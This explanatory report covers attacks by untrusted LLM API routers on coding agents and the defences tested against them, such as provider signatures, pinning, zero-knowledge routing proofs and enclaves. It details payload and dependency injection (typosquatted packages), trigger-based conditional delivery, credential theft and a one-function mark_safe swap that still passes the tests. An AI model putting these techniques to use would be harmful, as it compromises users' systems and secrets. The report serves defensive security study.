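Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 428 routers for this kind of tampering. They bought access to 28 on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities.

According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post based on the full paper, the researchers opened an account with each router and sent a coding agent's traffic through it. The agent ran every tool call it received in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could do no lasting harm. The sandbox recorded network connections, file changes and unusual processes, and a second agent reviewed the suspicious runs. The researchers counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it had turned a tool call into an attacker's command or software package.

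One paid router and eight free ones tampered with responses in transit. Seventeen of the free routers used Amazon Web Services keys that the researchers had planted in the traffic and were monitoring. One emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet, which held less than $50.

Liu and colleagues call the rewriting of tool calls payload injection. In a simple case, the router replaces an installer's web address with one the attacker controls. A subtler variant, dependency-targeted injection, changes the name of a package the agent is about to install. For example, `pip install requests` becomes `pip install reqeusts`, a package the attacker has already registered under the misspelled name. The download still comes from the official package registry, so a check on web addresses won't catch it. In secret exfiltration, the router copies passwords and keys without changing anything, and the client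 has no way to observe the copying.

A router can also wait for a trigger before it injects anything, which the researchers call conditional delivery. Two of the free routers did this. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other attacked only agents that ran commands without asking the user, and only on projects written in Rust or Go. A ten-request test would have missed the first router's attack, and a test on a Python project would have missed the second's, however long it ran. The count of nine is a minimum, since other routers may have had triggers that the tests did not activate.

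These results describe the cheap end of the market. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones were built from two open-source templates. The study didn't test OpenRouter or the large cloud platforms. Because it found only one offender among 28 paid routers, it also can't show whether paid access is safer.

Users can be exposed even if nobody in the chain set out to attack them. The researchers put poorly secured decoy routers online, and outsiders added these to their own relay chains. Traffic from 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then passed through the decoys and exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval, so an attacker could have taken control just by rewriting a command.

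Teams that run their own router face a related risk. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, a flaw in LiteLLM, a popular open-source router, let any logged-in user make the router send its provider keys to a server the user chose. LiteLLM's developers released fixes in August 2026.

### How coding agents respond to injected commands

Liu and colleagues showed that four agent programs accepted rewritten tool calls as valid messages, but didn't measure how often the agents would run them. In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls, which ran harmful commands, introduced bugs, stole private data or installed compromised packages. They recorded models' genuine responses on three software-repair tasks, then replayed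 them and inserted one malicious call at a random point in each run.

The researchers used four methods of increasing subtlety:

- The router replaces the whole response with the malicious call.
- It keeps the response and adds the malicious call at the end.
- It adds the call and has an LLM rewrite the explanation to match.
- It generates a new response by blending the model's normal next-token probabilities with those the model gives when told to include the attack.

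No agent blocked a malicious call with any method. This is unsurprising in the main test, where the researchers had set the agents to run everything without approval, but several more restrictive modes did no better. Claude Code's planning mode is meant to be read-only, but it enforces this by instructing the model, which doesn't stop a call that the router injects. Some agents ask a model to review risky actions, but they sent those requests through the same router. The study left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions, so it doesn't show how many attacks an attentive user would stop.

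The user may see little sign of an attack. In tests of Claude Code with four models, injection lowered the task completion rate by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points.

A harmful change can also be very small. In one of Luo and colleagues' tests, Claude Code was fixing a bug in Django, a web framework. The router changed one function in the model's edit from `conditional_escape` to `mark_safe`, which makes Django display text from users without disabling any code in it. An attacker could then plant a script that runs in other visitors' browsers. Every unit test still passed, and Claude Code reported a verified fix. In a larger test on APPS, a set of programming problems, 99.7% of the tampered solutions that passed the public tests contained the weakness the router had inserted.

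### Checks that the client can run alone

Liu and colleagues used attacks generated by their own scripts to test three defences that need no help from the provider. One, a policy gate, blocks commands that download from unapproved websites or install unapproved packages. It stopped all 1,000 attacks and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands. But attackers who knew about the gate got past it every time, for example by hosting their code on an approved site.

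The researchers also tried anomaly screening, which scores each tool call for suspicious features. It flagged 89% of plain injections and about half of the disguised ones, but also 6.7% of harmless calls. The remaining defence, a log of every request and response, helps investigators work out afterwards which sessions a router could have affected, but does not prevent tampering.

A similar list of approved sites and packages did much worse in Fu and colleagues' tests, stopping only 31% to 44% of attacks, probably because many of the attacks edited files or ran local commands and so involved no website or package name to check. Fu and colleagues also had a separate LLM review each call over a direct connection that bypassed the router. This stopped 39% to 64% of attacks, depending on the reviewing model and the method of injection. Nearly half of the calls that one reviewing model blocked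 were harmless.

Statistical tests of the responses can help detect tampering, but only after the agent has run the forged call. Luo and colleagues had their router ask the genuine model to rewrite the text around each forged call so that the style would match. Model equality testing still flagged 54% of these runs, which undercuts the paper's claim that nobody can detect such tampering after the fact. However, the test doesn't identify which response the router changed.

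All of these checks look for signs that a message is dangerous or unusual. The switch to `mark_safe` showed no such signs, because programmers use that function legitimately every day. To detect the switch, the client needs evidence of what the model originally wrote. A signature from the provider can supply this evidence without special hardware at the router. Liu and colleagues recommend such signatures, though they found no major provider that signed its tool calls. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) reports blocking the same attacks by running the router inside an enclave, which does require special hardware. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues that any workable defence must suit the incentives of providers as well as users and routers.

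### Inside a serving certificate

The serving certificate that Yao and colleagues designed for VeriRouter works as follows. The client attaches a fresh identifier, rid, to its request. The router chooses a model M, prepares R_m, the request that the model will receive, and picks a random number ρ. It sends all four values to the provider, which runs the model to get an answer Y and calculates:

c_req = Com(ReqHash(R_m); ρ)

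h_Y = H(Y)

d = H(rid ‖ M ‖ c_req ‖ h_Y)

σ = Sign(d)

ReqHash is a hash of all the messages in R_m, in order and with their roles. Com combines that hash with ρ to form a commitment. H is the hash function SHA-256, and ‖ means concatenation. The provider creates the signature σ with its secret key for model M. The certificate consists of rid, c_req, h_Y and σ.

The client hashes the answer it received and compares the result with h_Y. It checks that rid is the identifier it issued, then recalculates d using the model name in the router's response. Finally, it looks up that model's public key in a registry that the router can't alter and checks the signature.

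Each field prevents a different attack. The table illustrates this with the earlier example of a client who asks whether a father on warfarin can take ibuprofen, a question the rule assigns to a specialist medical model.

| What the router does | Field that exposes it | Why the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Returns a signed answer from last week | rid | The old certificate contains a different identifier |
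| Puts the specialist's name on a cheap model's answer | M | The signature doesn't match the specialist's key |
| Proves that one version of the request is permitted but sends the provider another | c_req | The proof and the certificate refer to different commitments |
| Deletes the warning about bleeding | h_Y | The shortened answer has a different hash |

The router can't repair the certificate by replacing a field, because that changes d and only the provider can sign the new value.

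The request commitment protects the client only alongside other evidence. The client never sees R_m, so the certificate by itself shows only that the provider answered some request, which might omit the client's instruction to list the risks. VeriRouter therefore adds a zero-knowledge proof that the request inside c_req is a permitted rewrite of the client's own. If a router added nothing to requests, it could skip the proof and reveal ρ, and the client could recalculate c_req.

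A serving certificate takes 3.84 milliseconds on average, which a user wouldn't notice because the model takes seconds to write an answer. The wait for verification is more noticeable. Because h_Y covers the whole answer, the client can't verify any part of it until the last word arrives, and an agent has to hold back every tool call until then.

A router could also send the same request several times and deliver whichever signed answer it prefers. If one answer in ten recommended a sponsor's painkiller, the router could keep trying until it got one that did, and the certificate would be valid because the specialist did write that answer. The router would have to pay for every attempt. A provider could prevent such retries by refusing to sign more than one answer for the same identifier.

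### Signing only what the agent acts on

A hash changes completely if a single byte changes, but honest routers often alter a message's format without changing its meaning. For example, a provider might return the tool call

`{"tool": "search", "limit": 5}`

and the router might pass it on as

`{"limit":5,"tool":"search"}`

A router may reorder the fields of a response, change its spacing or join the pieces of a streamed response. These changes don't affect what the agent does, but a signature over the original bytes no longer matches. When Luo and colleagues tested signatures over the full payload, the signature check rejected honest traffic as soon as the router reordered a field. VeriRouter's certificate would fail in the same way if the router reformatted Y, so the client must receive exactly the bytes the provider hashed.

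Luo and colleagues' own scheme, sign-c, signs less of the response. It places a gateway at the provider's end and a small program (a shim) next to the agent. Both convert each message to a standard form, written κ, before hashing it. For a response, this form keeps only what determines the agent's next action: the tool calls in order, with their identifiers, names and arguments, and the reason the model stopped writing. The two versions of the search call above have the same standard form, but changing the limit from 5 to 6 would change that form.

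The gateway signs

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

where s is the session, t the turn within it, q the request and c the part of the response that the agent acts on. The shim recalculates these values and lets the agent act only if they match and the signature is valid. A response replayed from an earlier turn fails because t is wrong, and an answer to another request fails because the hash of q is different.

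Luo and colleagues replayed 411 tampered coding responses, and the shim rejected all of them. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks such as banking and travel booking, the shim cut the attack's success rate from 74.6% to zero. It added a median of 2.97 milliseconds per call, or 0.0167% of the model's median response time.

The shim also accepted all 694 genuine AgentDojo responses, though a sample of that size is compatible with a true rate of wrongful rejection of up to about 0.4%. A bigger concern is that the tests of honest reformatting covered only reordered fields and changed spacing, on a single router program. They didn't cover streamed responses or translation between providers' formats. A router that offers many providers' models through one interface needs that translation, so the result may not hold for the services that need sign-c most.

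Sign-c doesn't cover ordinary text, so a router could delete the bleeding warning from the warfarin answer without invalidating the signature. That may be acceptable for a coding agent, which acts on tool calls, but not for a person reading medical advice. VeriRouter's certificate also covers the text, provided the router delivers it unchanged.

The two schemes also suit different kinds of routing. Sign-c can encrypt the body of each message between the shim and the gateway, so the router can read only the fields it needs to forward the message, such as the model's name. This hides the user's passwords and files from the router. But as with private inference, this encryption works only when the client names the model, because the router can't read the question. VeriRouter lets the router choose the model and add instructions, which is why it needs zero-knowledge proofs.

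### Stopping a downgrade to unsigned responses

A router that can't forge a provider's signature can still mount a downgrade attack by removing the signature and claiming that the provider doesn't sign its responses. If the client accepts unsigned responses, the router can tamper with them as freely as if the provider had never signed them.

Sign-c prevents this by pinning. For each route, the shim stores in advance whether the provider signs its responses and which public key it uses. The shim then treats an unsigned response on a pinned route as an error, whatever reason the router reports. Web browsers similarly ship with a list of sites that they must contact only over encrypted connections.

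The shim has to get each provider's policy and key without trusting the router. If it can reach the provider directly, it downloads them from the provider's website. On networks where all traffic passes through the router, they have to come with the shim's signed installation package. This fails if the router's operator also supplies the shim. A reseller could then ship a version containing its own key, and the shim would accept whatever the reseller signed.

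Luo and colleagues list what a dishonest router can still try on a pinned route. If the router strips the signature or claims that the provider doesn't sign responses, the shim detects that the signature is missing. If the router forges a signature or sends the request to a model with a different key, verification fails. Its only other option is to withhold the response, which the user will notice as an outage.

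Sign-c leaves identity fields out of the signature and relies on the pinned key to expose a change of model, so its protection depends on how providers assign their keys. If a provider used the same key for an expensive model and a cheap one, a switch between them would go undetected. VeriRouter avoids this by including the model's name in what the provider signs.

Pinning also makes fallback less flexible. Suppose the specialist's provider goes down and an honest router switches to a provider that doesn't sign. The shim rejects the unsigned answer, just as it would in a downgrade attack. To keep fallback working, the client has to pin a key for every model it would accept.

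### What a valid signature leaves open

Provider signatures don't stop a router from stealing secrets. The router receives the client's request before the provider signs anything, and it can copy a password from the request while passing every message on unchanged. Encryption between the client and the provider would prevent this, as would keeping credentials out of prompts and files the agent reads.

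A signature also proves who signed an answer but not which weights produced it, so the specialist model's provider could run a quantised copy or a much smaller model and sign the result under the specialist's name.

The certificate gives no protection if the router and the provider collude, or if the router's operator steals the provider's signing key. Security therefore depends heavily on whose public keys the registry accepts. For a closed model, the registry can list only keys that the developer has published, which keeps resellers from posing as the source. An open model can have dozens of legitimate hosts, each with its own key. If the router's operator secretly owns one of those hosts, it can send the warfarin question there, sign whatever comes back and give the client a certificate that passes every check.

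## Proving in zero knowledge that the router followed its rules

A provider can truthfully sign an answer even when the router was not allowed to choose that model or send that request. To rule out both violations, the client needs evidence about the router's decisions, but the data behind those decisions is private. Yao and colleagues designed VeriRouter to provide this evidence through two zero-knowledge proofs. The selection proof shows that the router's committed rule permits the chosen model. The rewrite proof shows that the request sent to the model is a permitted version of the client's request, and the provider's serving certificate ties that request to the answer.

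### What the operator commits to

Before serving any queries, the operator stores its semantic index in two tables. One holds the references' vectors and model names, and the other holds the links between neighbours on each layer.

The operator builds a Merkle tree from the table by hashing its rows in pairs, then hashing those hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash, the root, is left. The operator combines the root with a secret random number and publishes the result as the commitment. To prove that a row belongs to the table, the router needs only the hashes along the path from that row to the root, which is 24 hashes for a table of ten million rows. The zero-knowledge proof hides both the row and the path, so the client learns only that the router used a row from the committed table.

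Because the paths are so short, the size of the index hardly affects proving time. For the smallest searches that Yao and colleagues tested, proving took 9.23 seconds with 10,000 references and 9.35 seconds with ten million.

The operator also publishes the search settings, including the entry point, the length of the shortlist and the number of references returned, and the auditor approves them along with the commitments.

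### Scoring the references

The client and the router each compute the request's vector with the same encoder, and the client checks the selection proof against the vector it computed. Otherwise, the router could search correctly with the wrong vector, such as one for a question about shopping, and still produce a valid proof.

This makes the client do more work than the advertised checking time of about 12 milliseconds, which covers both proofs and the certificate but not running the encoder. The client must run its own copy of the encoder or trust a service to run it. The two vectors must also match exactly after rounding to 16 bits, so an honest proof will fail if one coordinate rounds differently on the client's hardware. The client could avoid this mismatch by sending its own vector with the request, but it could then choose a vector that leads to an expensive model.

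The router compares the request with a reference by calculating a score:

score = Σ (q_i − z)(v_i − z) + b

Here q_i and v_i are the coordinates of the request and the reference, z represents zero in the 16-bit format, and b is a constant that keeps every score positive. A higher score means a closer match. The format limits the size of the scores, so a dishonest router can't exploit arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime.

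The vectors in the tests have 1,536 coordinates, and each search scores up to 2,048 references, which takes up to about 3.1 million multiplications. A search can use the same score several times, so the router proves each score once and stores it in a private table, where the rest of the proof can look it up. VeriRouter also scores four references at a time against a shared copy of the request's vector, which cuts the rows of arithmetic in the proof by about 64%.

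### Following the search through the graph

VeriRouter uses HNSW, the layered graph search introduced earlier, which works down from a sparse top layer to a bottom layer that holds every reference. The search above the bottom layer is easy to prove because it is at only one reference at a time. At each step, the proof opens that reference's list of neighbours from the committed graph and compares their scores. It checks that the router moved to the best neighbour, or dropped down a layer if no neighbour scored better than the current reference. The search of the bottom layer starts at the reference where this descent ends.

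In the bottom layer, the search keeps track of many references using two priority queues, which are lists that always return the item with the highest priority next. The candidate queue holds references whose neighbours the search has yet to examine, and returns the most similar one first. The shortlist holds the best references found so far, up to a fixed number, and returns the least similar one first.

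In each round, the search takes the best candidate and examines its neighbours. An unseen neighbour joins both queues if the shortlist has room or if it is better than the worst reference there, which then drops out. The search stops when it runs out of candidates, or when the best one left is worse than everything on a full shortlist.

### Checking a queue without replaying it

A general-purpose prover handles this search by proving that an ordinary program ran correctly. Yao and colleagues used two for comparison, SP1 and Jolt. Both are zero-knowledge virtual machines, which prove the steps of a program as it runs. Each time an item enters or leaves a queue, the program rearranges part of its memory, and the proof has to account for every change. If the search is instead written directly as a set of equations, they have to be fixed before the query arrives, so they must leave room for the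 longest possible queue at every step.

VeriRouter instead checks a history of what entered the queue, what came out and when. A history is valid if it meets these conditions:

1. The items that entered are exactly the items that came out plus those left at the end.
2. No item came out while one with a higher priority was waiting.
3. The list of items left at the end is in order of priority.

To check the first condition, the proof has to compare two lists that may be in different orders. It turns each item into a number and tests whether

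(γ + a_1)(γ + a_2)… = (γ + b_1)(γ + b_2)…

for a random γ. If the lists contain the same items, the products are always equal. If the lists differ, the products almost never match, because γ comes from an enormous range. The third condition only requires comparing neighbouring items.

The second condition takes more work because an item could, in principle, conflict with any other. For each item r, the checker finds p, the last item with a lower priority that came out before r. It then checks that

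Out(p) < In(r) < Out(r)

where In and Out are the times at which an item entered and left. If there is no such p, Out(p) counts as 0, and an item still in the queue at the end has an Out time of infinity. Checking p is enough. If any lower-priority item came out while r was waiting, then p came out at the same time or later, so r was waiting then too.

Suppose items a, b and c have priorities 5, 9 and 7. Pushing adds an item and popping removes one. In one history, the router pushes a, pushes b, pops b, pushes c and pops c. In another, it pushes a, pushes b, pops a and pops b.

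| History | Item | In | Out | Last lower-priority item out before it | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | b | 2 | 3 | none | 0 < 2 < 3 |
| Valid | c | 4 | 5 | none | 0 < 4 < 5 |
| Valid | a | 1 | ∞ | none | 0 < 1 < ∞ |
| Invalid | a | 1 | 3 | none | 0 < 1 < 3 |
| Invalid | b | 2 | 4 | a, out at 3 | 3 < 2 is false |

The invalid history fails because the router pushed b at time 2 and then popped the lower-priority a at time 3, when the queue should have released b first. If the router had popped a before pushing b, the history would have passed.

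The checker finds p with a stack, which is faster than comparing every pair of items. It goes through the items in the order they came out. Before adding each one to the stack, it discards items from the top until it reaches one with a lower priority, which is p. For items with priorities 4, 9 and 7, the checker adds 4, then 9. When it reaches 7, it discards 9 and finds 4. Each item enters the stack once and leaves at most once, so the work is proportional to the length of the history.

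Two valid queue histories might describe different searches, so the proof links them. The neighbours examined in each round must be those that the committed graph lists for the candidate just removed from the queue. The proof also sorts a copy of all these neighbours so that repeats are adjacent, and counts only the first appearance of each. Only references added to the shortlist may enter the candidate queue.

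Finally, the proof takes the best references from the shortlist and checks that at least one names the chosen model, M. The router wraps the proofs of the scores, the descent and the bottom-layer search in a single outer proof, which also confirms that they all used the same scores. The client receives about 0.15 MiB and does not learn which reference named M.

### Proving a permitted rewrite

VeriRouter's rewriting rule keeps the client's messages whole and in order, and allows additions only from committed banks of text. The rewrite proof therefore covers requests of the form

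R_m = G_0, wrap(x_1), G_1, wrap(x_2), …, wrap(x_n), G_n

where x_1 to x_n are the client's messages, each G is a group of inserted messages (possibly empty), and wrap(x) is a client message with any fragments attached before or after its text. One bank holds the whole messages and another holds the fragments.

For the client asking about warfarin and ibuprofen, the router might add a message telling the model to answer as a pharmacist, and put "Patient's question:" before the client's text. If both additions are in the banks, the router can prove that the rewrite is permitted. If the router deletes "List the risks before you advise" from the client's message, it can't produce a valid proof, because every permitted rewrite contains the whole message.

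Inserting whole messages adds almost no proving time because the bank already holds their hashes. But a fragment becomes part of a client message, so the router has to hash the combined text inside the proof. When Yao and colleagues raised the maximum number of fragments on each side of a message from one to eight, the average proving time rose from 6.33 to 15.57 seconds.

Proving also takes longer when messages are long. It took 2.26 seconds when the longest client message was 256 bytes and 8.06 seconds when it was 4 KiB, the largest size tested. Coding agents often send whole files, and if proving time kept growing in proportion to length, a 100 KiB file would take more than three minutes.

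Many honest rewrites don't fit this form. A router that adds search results from the live web can't put them in a bank beforehand, and every update to a bank needs a new commitment. Under this form, a router also can't shorten a conversation that is too long for the model or remove a patient's name before forwarding a question, because both change the client's messages. Yao and colleagues suggest adding a proof of inference for any model that rewrites a request.

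The proof also does not cover the settings sent with a request, because the hash of R_m includes the messages, their roles and their order, but not the temperature, the maximum answer length or the amount of reasoning requested. A router could send the right messages to the right model but request minimal reasoning to save money. The answer would pass every check unless the provider also signed the settings or used a separate key for each level of reasoning.

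### Proving times

For the selection tests, Yao and colleagues built an index from 55,361 reference embeddings in RouteLLM's public data and searched it with 1,531 other queries. They ran everything on a cloud machine with 32 virtual CPUs and 256 GiB of memory. The selection figures below are averages over seven search sizes, and the rewrite figures are averages over five message lengths.

| Task | VeriRouter | SP1 | Jolt |
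|---|---|---|---|
| Selection proof | 21.92 s | 477 min | out of memory |
| Peak memory for selection | 27.7 GiB | 172 GiB | over 256 GiB |
| Rewrite proof | 4.24 s | 17.6 min | 7.1 min |
| Queue check, 100,000 operations | 65.7 s | 56.9 min | out of memory |

VeriRouter proved selection about 1,300 times faster than SP1, but the queue check can explain only a small part of that difference. A search that scores at most 2,048 references needs fewer than 10,000 queue operations, and SP1 proved 10,000 in 6.2 minutes, while its selection proofs took 228 to 707 minutes. Those times depended mainly on how many references the search scored, so SP1 probably spent most of the time calculating scores and checking rows against the commitment. Scoring is also the largest part of VeriRouter's proof at nearly every size.

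The queue check helped more in the version that Yao and colleagues wrote directly as equations in Plonky2, the proof system underlying VeriRouter. Without the check, replaying 1,000 queue operations took 29.5 seconds, and replaying 5,000 ran out of memory. With the check, 5,000 operations took 3.68 seconds.

These proofs are fast enough for some services but expensive. Running both one after the other takes about 26 seconds, so a machine like the one in the tests could handle about 3,300 queries a day. At an assumed price of 4 cents per CPU-hour, the proofs would cost about a cent per query. An easy question sent to a small model often costs less than that, so proving the router's choice could cancel the savings from routing.

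### How long the client waits

Neither proof depends on the answer, so the router can start proving as soon as it has chosen the model and prepared the request. The client then waits only for whatever part of the 26 seconds of proving remains when the model finishes its answer.

Yao and colleagues measured the added delay on 1,388 multi-turn conversations from MT-Bench-101. Without verification, a turn took 28.68 seconds on average. Selecting and proving a model on every turn added 4.08 seconds, or about 14%. Overlapping the work hid 84% of the proving time.

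The average delay depends heavily on how long the answers take. Suppose the two proofs take 25 seconds. A client whose answer takes 40 seconds waits no longer than usual, but one whose answer takes 5 seconds waits another 20. Routers usually send easy questions to small, fast models, so the queries that save the most money will often have the longest delays relative to their answer times. Faster models would make this worse. The client could read an answer while the proofs are still running, but an agent that edits files or sends payments should wait for them to finish.

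If the client keeps one model for the whole session, later turns need only a rewrite proof, and Yao and colleagues report an average delay of 0.11 seconds per turn.

That figure may understate the wait on the first turn. The conversations averaged three turns, so a first-turn delay of 4.08 seconds, the same as for a turn with per-turn selection, would alone add about 1.3 seconds to the average. The figure could be lower because first answers took unusually long to write, or because the calculation spread the selection proof over the whole conversation. If a real session spread the proof out this way, the client might read the first answer, and perhaps the second, before learning whether the model was eligible.

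### An eligible model may be a poor choice

The selection proof shows that at least one of the returned references names M. It doesn't show that M was the most common choice among them, or that the closest reference named it. Suppose the search for the warfarin question returns twenty references. Nineteen name the specialist medical model and one names the cheap general model. The router can still send the question to the general model and produce a valid proof.

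A router that wants to save money can do this whenever a cheap model appears anywhere in the results. If 5% of the references near a typical query name the cheap model, and each reference is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of k references names it is

1 − 0.95^k

This is 23% when the search returns five references, 64% when it returns twenty and 92% when it returns fifty. A client therefore needs to know k and how the operator assigned models to references to judge how much assurance the proof gives.

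Returning fewer references limits the router's freedom but makes small errors more likely to exclude a good model. In the comparison of 16-bit and full-precision searches mentioned earlier, the model named by the full-precision search's best match was missing from the 16-bit results for about 8% of queries when the search returned five references, and about 4% when it returned fifty.

A stricter rule could require the router to use the model named in the closest reference, or the one named most often. The proof already establishes the order of the final references, so checking the closest one should add little work. But the router would then have no permitted alternative if the required model were unavailable. VeriRouter's looser rule lets the router switch to another eligible model, though the proof gives no evidence that the preferred one had failed.

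Many routers choose in ways that the proof doesn't cover. Some use a learned selector to pick from the eligible models, and Yao and colleagues leave this step to a separate proof of inference. Even for a network as small as GPT-2, the fastest such proof described earlier took up to 25 seconds, which could double the total time. OpenRouter's default rule for choosing a host depends on prices, recent outages and a random draw. Proving that the router followed this rule would require trustworthy outage records and a source of randomness that the router can't control.

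A valid selection proof is also compatible with a manipulated query, since the router searches with whatever text it receives.

### One choice for a whole session

Keeping one model for a session reduces the computation needed for the proof and prevents later text from changing the route. However, the router then chooses the model for the whole session from the first request alone. Suppose the client begins with "Can you help me write a note to my father?" and the router correctly picks the cheap general model. Three turns later, the client asks whether he can take ibuprofen with warfarin. The question goes to the general model, and the proof is valid because the model hasn't changed.

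The reverse case wastes money. If the session begins with a hard medical question, the specialist model also answers the later thank-you message and the request to fix a typo.

In VeriRouter, the client chooses between the two arrangements when the session starts. Each request contains the whole conversation so far, so a client could carry the history into a new session when the subject changes. This would trigger a new selection and proof, but the client or its software would have to notice the change. Per-turn selection makes a new selection automatically and adds about four seconds per turn on average.

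### Rival proofs of the same search

VeriRouter is a recent preprint, and no other team appears to have reproduced its results. Its comparisons are with general-purpose provers and a direct replay in Plonky2, so they don't show how it performs against other specialised systems. Several such systems now prove vector searches, mostly for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a service finds relevant documents and gives them to a model. None was tested on routing, but a router's index has the same structure as the indexes these systems search.

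The closest rival is *Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026), which also proves an HNSW search over a private, committed index but changes the algorithm first. In place of two queues, it keeps one shortlist and marks each reference whose neighbours the search has already examined. It then adds all the new neighbours in one batch and keeps the closest, so the order in which they arrive doesn't matter. For example, if the shortlist has room for two references and holds those at distances 5 and 8 from the request, adding neighbours at distances 3, 7 and 9 always leaves the references at 3 and 5. Avramov and colleagues prove that this version returns the same references as the original search if it has enough steps to finish.

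Atlas gives every search a fixed number of steps and stops any search that exceeds it, even if better references remain. When the limit was high enough for 95% of searches to finish, the share that found the true nearest neighbour fell by less than one percentage point on data that needed no rounding. For a router, stopping early could change which models are eligible, so the step limit would have to be part of the committed rule. VeriRouter never stops a search early, but it can't prove one that exceeds its published size limits.

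For vectors with 128 coordinates, Atlas proved a search of one million in 0.80 seconds and one of 100 million in 1.98 seconds. With 960 coordinates and a wider search, the proof took 36.66 seconds on a machine with 96 processor cores. VeriRouter's proofs took 9 to 37 seconds with 1,536 coordinates on a smaller machine, so it is unclear which system would be faster for routing.

Atlas's tests suggest a way to make either system faster. In a RAG service, shortening the vectors to 128 coordinates cut proving time from 13.3 to 4.3 seconds but lowered the answer-quality score by 3.5 to 6.1 points out of 100. A router could shorten its vectors too, and might lose less quality because it only has to find a suitable model, not the exact passage that answers a question, though this would need testing.

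*zkRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also proves HNSW searches. According to Avramov and colleagues, it keeps both queues and reveals how many steps the search took on each layer. In their comparison, zkRAG took 51.5 seconds on one processor thread, while Atlas took 18.6 on a similar processor. VeriRouter hides the exact number of steps, but if the router uses a smaller proof for shorter searches, the client can see which size it chose and learn something about the search's length. Using the largest size every time would prevent this, but each proof would take about 37 seconds instead of an average of 22.

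*VERIF* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) and *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) use a simpler index that groups vectors into clusters and searches only the nearest clusters. The search follows the same pattern for every query, which makes it easier to prove, but it misses close matches in other clusters. V3DB also compresses its vectors, and in tests by Avramov and colleagues it found the true nearest neighbour at most half the time. A router with such an index might often pick a model based on the wrong references, though a near miss would do no harm if it led to the same model.

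V3DB's other idea may be more useful for routing. The service commits to each version of its data, answers queries without a proof, and produces a proof only if somebody challenges the result. Qiu and colleagues report that their prototype generates proofs up to 22 times faster than a version without their shortcuts, and that checking a proof takes milliseconds. A router that worked this way would add no delay to ordinary answers. If clients challenged 1% of answers, it would need only a hundredth of the capacity required to prove them all.

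This works only if the router cannot change its account of how it handled a query after a client challenges it. The client would need to keep the request, the answer and the provider's certificate naming the model, and the router would need to keep each version of its index for as long as clients could challenge it. A router that had used an ineligible model could not then produce a valid proof. However, the client asking about warfarin would have read the answer, and perhaps acted on it, before finding out that the model was ineligible.

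## Trusted hardware in routers and model servers

Trusted hardware can enforce a routing rule before the answer goes out, and it adds only milliseconds, while VeriRouter's proofs take tens of seconds. The operator runs the part of the router that handles queries inside an enclave. Code there runs at close to normal speed, so it can follow rules that would be slow to prove, such as one that scores each query with a neural network. But the client has to trust the hardware's maker and the hardware's resistance to attack.

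### Opening an attested session

Before it sends a query, the client has to establish that it is talking to an enclave and that the enclave is running code it trusts. Wang and Tian use these steps in their router:

1. When the enclave starts, it generates two pairs of keys in its own memory, one for encrypting sessions and one for signing records.
2. The client sends the enclave a challenge, which is a fresh random number.
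3. The hardware signs a statement that contains the challenge, the measurement (the hash of the code in the enclave) and both public keys.
4. The client checks that the signature traces back to the hardware's maker, that the challenge is its own, and that the measurement is on a list it keeps of code it trusts.
5. The client opens an encrypted channel with the enclave's key, and only then sends the query.

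Without the challenge, the operator could present an old statement, for example from an enclave whose keys an attacker has since stolen. If the statement did not include the keys, the operator could forward one from a real enclave but end the client's encrypted connection on an ordinary machine, where it could read everything. The client should also check the evidence before sending its query, because otherwise it has already revealed the text if the check fails.

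In at least 95% of Wang and Tian's tests, checking the statement took 4.8 milliseconds and setting up the encrypted session took 4.0 milliseconds. The client does both once per session, not once per query.

A client can use a matching measurement to confirm which code is running, but not whether that code is trustworthy. To check that, someone has to read the source, build it and confirm that the result has the expected measurement. The build must be reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces exactly the same program. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* adds a public log where the operator can add entries but not remove them. The client accepts a measurement only if it appears in the log, so the operator can't secretly give one client a special version of the code.

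### Contracts for individual queries

The same enclave code could send one query to a specialist medical model and the next to a cheap general model, and its measurement would be identical both times. An operator could build the list of permitted routes into the code so that the measurement covered it, but clients would then have to approve a new measurement each time the operator added a provider or changed a price.

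Wang and Tian therefore keep the code fixed and have the client send a contract once the session is open:

C = (R_0, R, F, k, h_Π)

R is the set of permitted routes. A route is a particular model at a particular provider, reached through a particular account and web address. R_0 contains the routes the router may start with. F lists the permitted fallbacks, each with a fallback guard, which is the set of failures that allow it. The router may make at most k attempts. h_Π is the hash of the price table the client has agreed to.

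The operator signs a policy in the same form, and the enclave permits only what both documents allow. Suppose A is the specialist medical model at one provider and B is the same model at another.

| Term | Client's contract | Operator's policy | What the enclave enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting routes | A | A or B | A |
| Failures that permit a move from A to B | timeout, rate limit | timeout, server error | timeout |
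| Maximum attempts | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The enclave rejects the request before contacting any provider if the price tables differ at all or if the two documents have no starting route in common.

The table below applies Wang and Tian's example contract, described earlier, which permits B only after a retriable failure at A.

| What the router did | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeded | Accept | A is a permitted start |
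| A timed out, then B succeeded | Accept | A timeout permits the move to B |
| B succeeded | Reject | B is not a permitted start |
| A failed in a way that rules out a retry, then B succeeded | Reject | That failure does not permit the move |
| A timed out, then B′ succeeded | Reject | B′ is the same model and provider at a different address |

A check that looked only at destinations would accept the first four.

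The enclave can switch routes only until it passes on the first piece of the answer. If the provider fails after that, the request ends without a signed record. The client may be left with a partial answer, but never one that begins with one model and ends with another.

### The signed trace

When the answer is complete, the enclave signs a record of every attempt, in order, with its address and outcome. The record also contains a hash of the answer and the expected charge. With prices in dollars per million tokens, the charge is

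β = (λ_i(n_i − n_c) + λ_c n_c + λ_o n_o) / 10^6

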